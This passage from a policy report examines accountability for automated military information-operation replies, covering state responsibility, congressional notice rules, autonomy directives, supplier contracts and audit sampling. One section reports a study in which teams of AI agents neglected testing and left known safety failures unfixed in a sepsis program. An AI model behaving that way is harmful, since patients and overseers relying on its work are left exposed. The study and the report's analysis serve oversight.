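| An invented sentence that went out without review | The commander who approved release without review |
| A false draft that a reviewer passed | The reviewer, if they had the records and time to check them; otherwise whoever set the workload |
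| A model that its supplier changed without notice | The supplier, and whoever signed a contract that allowed this |
| A cleared fact that an attacker altered | Whoever had the job of protecting the list |

### Which state is legally responsible

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, and armed forces are state organs. Under Article 7, this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, if it was acting in an official capacity. A colonel who releases a denial against orders is therefore still acting for the United States, but a colonel who complains about reporters on a private account normally is not. The rank of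 the person who approved a response does not change the state's responsibility to other states.

Responsibility can be harder to assign in a coalition. If American PSYOP troops work under a foreign officer but an American commander still approves their messages, the United States is clearly responsible for the messages. If the foreign officer could also approve them, both states might be responsible.

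The articles do not mention software, but most lawyers would probably treat an automated reply as the conduct of the armed force that ran the system, much as they would treat a leaflet the force had printed. A government would gain little by arguing that nobody ordered what the model wrote, because it would also be responsible for a soldier who disobeyed orders.

A state is legally responsible only if the conduct also breaches an international obligation, and most false or insulting statements do not. A campaign might breach one if it amounted to coercive intervention in another country's affairs, though governments disagree about when propaganda becomes coercive. A state that commits a breach must stop it and make reparation, which can include an acknowledgement or a formal apology. In the checkpoint case, the shooting might well be a breach, but the false denial probably would not be.

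### Who can correct the harm

The unit that controls the account can usually correct a delegated reply fastest. But a correction is also a message, so it might need separate approval under a strict reading of the approval rules. A superior who delegates the power to deny a story should therefore also delegate the power to withdraw the denial. If the ambassador has repeated the denial, the unit must also tell the embassy at once, because only the ambassador can retract what he or she said.

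Software can spread an error faster than a person can, but a good log makes the error easier to undo. If a faulty template has produced 500 replies a day for three days, the log should identify all 1,500. Once a person has checked the wording of a correction, the software can post it under each reply. Deleting the replies quietly would stop new readers from seeing the false claim but would leave earlier readers believing it.

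A person wrongly accused in a reply has few ways to force a correction. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main American law that lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, excludes libel and claims that arise in a foreign country. The articles on state responsibility deal mostly with claims by other states. A resident near the checkpoint would have to rely on the military's complaints procedure, if it had one, or persuade the host government to take up the case.

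### What the military must tell Congress

Nobody outside the government knows who sent a clandestine message, so the public often cannot demand an explanation and members of Congress have to ask instead. Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, gives them some of the information they need. It affirms that the secretary of defense may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment, including in response to foreign influence campaigns and outside areas of active hostilities. It also classes these operations as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the presidential finding that covert action requires. Lawfare pointed out that Congress was extending a model it had already developed for military cyber operations.

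The secretary must brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses at least once a quarter on significant operations, including every clandestine one. Each briefing has to break the operations down by command and cover the legal authority for them.

Section 1631 also limits delegation. Its definition of a clandestine operation covers only those that the president or the secretary has authorised, so a colonel who started one alone could not rely on that definition. But once the secretary has authorised an operation, the section does not stop a colonel, or a program, from approving individual messages within it.

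A campaign could begin just after one briefing and do most of its harm before the next. In December 2022 Congress added a faster requirement, section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. When a combatant commander approves a new PSYOP plan or changes the scope of an existing one, the secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of its execution. The notice describes the plan's objectives, audience, methods, staff, cost and expected duration. The secretary must also report on all such plans every year.

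The section leaves "change in scope" undefined. If a command kept a plan's audience and objectives but let software release the messages, its lawyers could argue that the scope was the same and that Congress need not hear about the change until the annual report. But the 48-hour notice has to describe a plan's tactics and procedures, so the section is probably better read as requiring a new notice for a switch to automatic release. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the section.

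### Messages that reach Americans

Section 398 also bars the department from spending money on clandestine PSYOP designed to influence American politics, policies or opinions, or to influence media that American organisations produce for Americans. The rule depends on what the operation is designed to do, so a clandestine campaign in Tagalog would not break it just because some Americans read it. The rule does not cover openly attributed messages.

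An older provision bars the department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, has long interpreted such bans to cover material whose government source is hidden. The Smith-Mundt Act, which people often cite in this debate, restricts the State Department and the government's international broadcasters, not the military.

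Automated replies in English are the hardest case because a program often cannot determine where a user lives and might answer thousands of Americans in a day. Title 10 makes the secretary's principal adviser on information operations responsible for managing this risk and for setting standards for when the military acknowledges its messages. A headquarters could set its software to skip accounts that appear to be American, then check a sample to see how often the filter failed.

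Special Operations Command's request for software that writes messages aimed at its critics carries a greater legal risk. Some of those critics could be American reporters, and a clandestine message designed to change a reporter's mind would break the ban.

### Does the autonomous weapons directive apply?

Directive 3000.09 almost certainly does not cover automated replies. The January 2023 version applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It covers "non-kinetic" force, but a reply to a post isn't force in any ordinary sense.

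The directive is still a useful model because it shows what the Department of Defense requires when a machine's mistakes could kill people. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, its mission or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. Operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off. A new kind of bait from a hostile group would be a good reason to repeat the review of a reply system.

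The directive also sets a strict standard for human choice. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. By the same reasoning, an officer who picks ten posts for the software to answer has chosen them, but telling it to answer every post about the checkpoint would not count as choosing.

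The 2020 principles cover reply systems because they apply to the department's AI in general. Under these principles, personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI, and must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they are too broad to settle who approves a reply or how many errors are acceptable.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and it is unconfirmed whether the new version has come out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that treats the software behind a strike as a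 weapon system. That definition would still leave out a program that answers posts, because it covers only software that helps to decide what to attack. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which is more likely to apply to such a program.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Senior leaders can discipline an officer who breaks the rules, but they are much less likely to stop a campaign that they want themselves, as the vaccine case showed. The memorandum also expressly creates no right that a private person could enforce in court.

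### Contractors and AI suppliers

A government does not escape legal responsibility by hiring a company to run its accounts. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles, a person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. But Article 7, which makes a state responsible even when its organs disobey instructions, does not cover people who fall only under Article 8, so a contractor who goes well beyond the instructions may no longer be acting for the state. Under the commission's commentary, a contractor who ignores one instruction still acts for the state if the state had effective control of the operation. In principle, a government could therefore benefit from supervising its contractors loosely, which is a good reason for domestic rules to require close supervision. The Pentagon's own review found that such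 supervision was lacking in the vaccine campaign.

Military courts seldom have power over contractors, so punishment mostly means withholding payment, ending the contract or excluding the company from later ones. These penalties are hard to use unless the contract sets out what the company must do. A contract for a reply system should at least require the company to keep logs, report errors within a fixed time and let auditors examine the logs and error reports.

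The company that supplies the language model may know nothing about the checkpoint and usually can't see the military's records, but it can fairly be held accountable for what it controls, including honest test results, warnings about known weaknesses and notice of any change to the model. A new version may make different mistakes, so an unannounced update could invalidate the headquarters' tests. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander whose agency enforces this rule will have little excuse for not knowing that the model has changed.

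Agencies must also make sure that no supplier can disable such a system or prevent its use. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The terms would prevent a supplier from switching off a reply system during a crisis, but they also leave the military as the only party able to stop it, and a supplier that objected to a deceptive campaign could lose its contract. During the vaccine campaign, the complaint that reached the White House came from Facebook, whose business did not depend on the Pentagon.

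### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

Responsibility can also get lost inside the software. Special Operations Command asked for systems of several AI agents with specialised roles, and research suggests that such teams can behave worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on the same tasks. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both on the data they had, so the result showed which goal the agents put first. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

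The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, about 35 points for two other models, and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A headquarters therefore cannot judge a team by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

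Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

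Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, who could change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, but the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, and raised the share by about 32 points.

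All the models came from one company, another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, and no task involved answering posts. But the same failure could easily occur in a reply system. One agent might collect the patrol log, a second write the denial and a third post it. The second could notice that the log omits visiting units and carry on, because collecting facts is not its job. A headquarters using such a team should give one agent the job of checking the finished reply against the hostile post and the records, and the power to block the reply. This agent cannot be accountable in the way an officer can, so a named person must still answer for the system. A human staff may need a similar arrangement, since five reviewers can each assume that another has read the log.

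### A checklist and an audit

Before a headquarters turns on a reply system, it should have:

- a named approver for each rule or template, and a named successor for when that officer changes post
- a log of every reply, including the post it answered, the facts it used, the model version, the rule that released it and any human reviewer
- a label that tells readers which military sent the reply and whether software wrote it
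- a stop control that the duty officer can use at any hour without asking permission
- a correction procedure with a deadline, and a way for local people to complain in their own language
- regular audits by people outside the unit

Replies that people send under delegated authority need nearly all of this too. The military cannot label a message for readers if it is hiding the source, so the log should record who decided to hide the source and why. Section 1631 offers a partial precedent for the audits. It requires the secretary to designate an office to measure the effects of information operations, and that office must be independent of the units that conduct or support them.

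Suppose auditors choose 300 replies at random from a month's output, check each against the records and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct replies is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

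The audit therefore supports an error rate below about 1%. That may be good enough for a few replies a day, but not for the 10,000 a day considered earlier. To support a rate below 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 replies without an error. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6%.

At half an hour per reply, checking 300 replies takes 150 hours, or most of a week for four people. A headquarters whose officers approve only 200 messages a year could check them all in 100 hours instead of sampling. The error-rate calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 replies supports an error rate below about 2%.

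A random sample can miss rare but dangerous replies. If one reply in 200 accuses a named person, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two of them on average, so auditors should check all such replies separately. An audit's result applies only to the month sampled, and auditors should repeat the audit when the model changes or a new kind of hostile story appears. The headquarters should decide before the audit what error rate will make it switch the system off, because a commander who depends on the software may be tempted to excuse a bad result.
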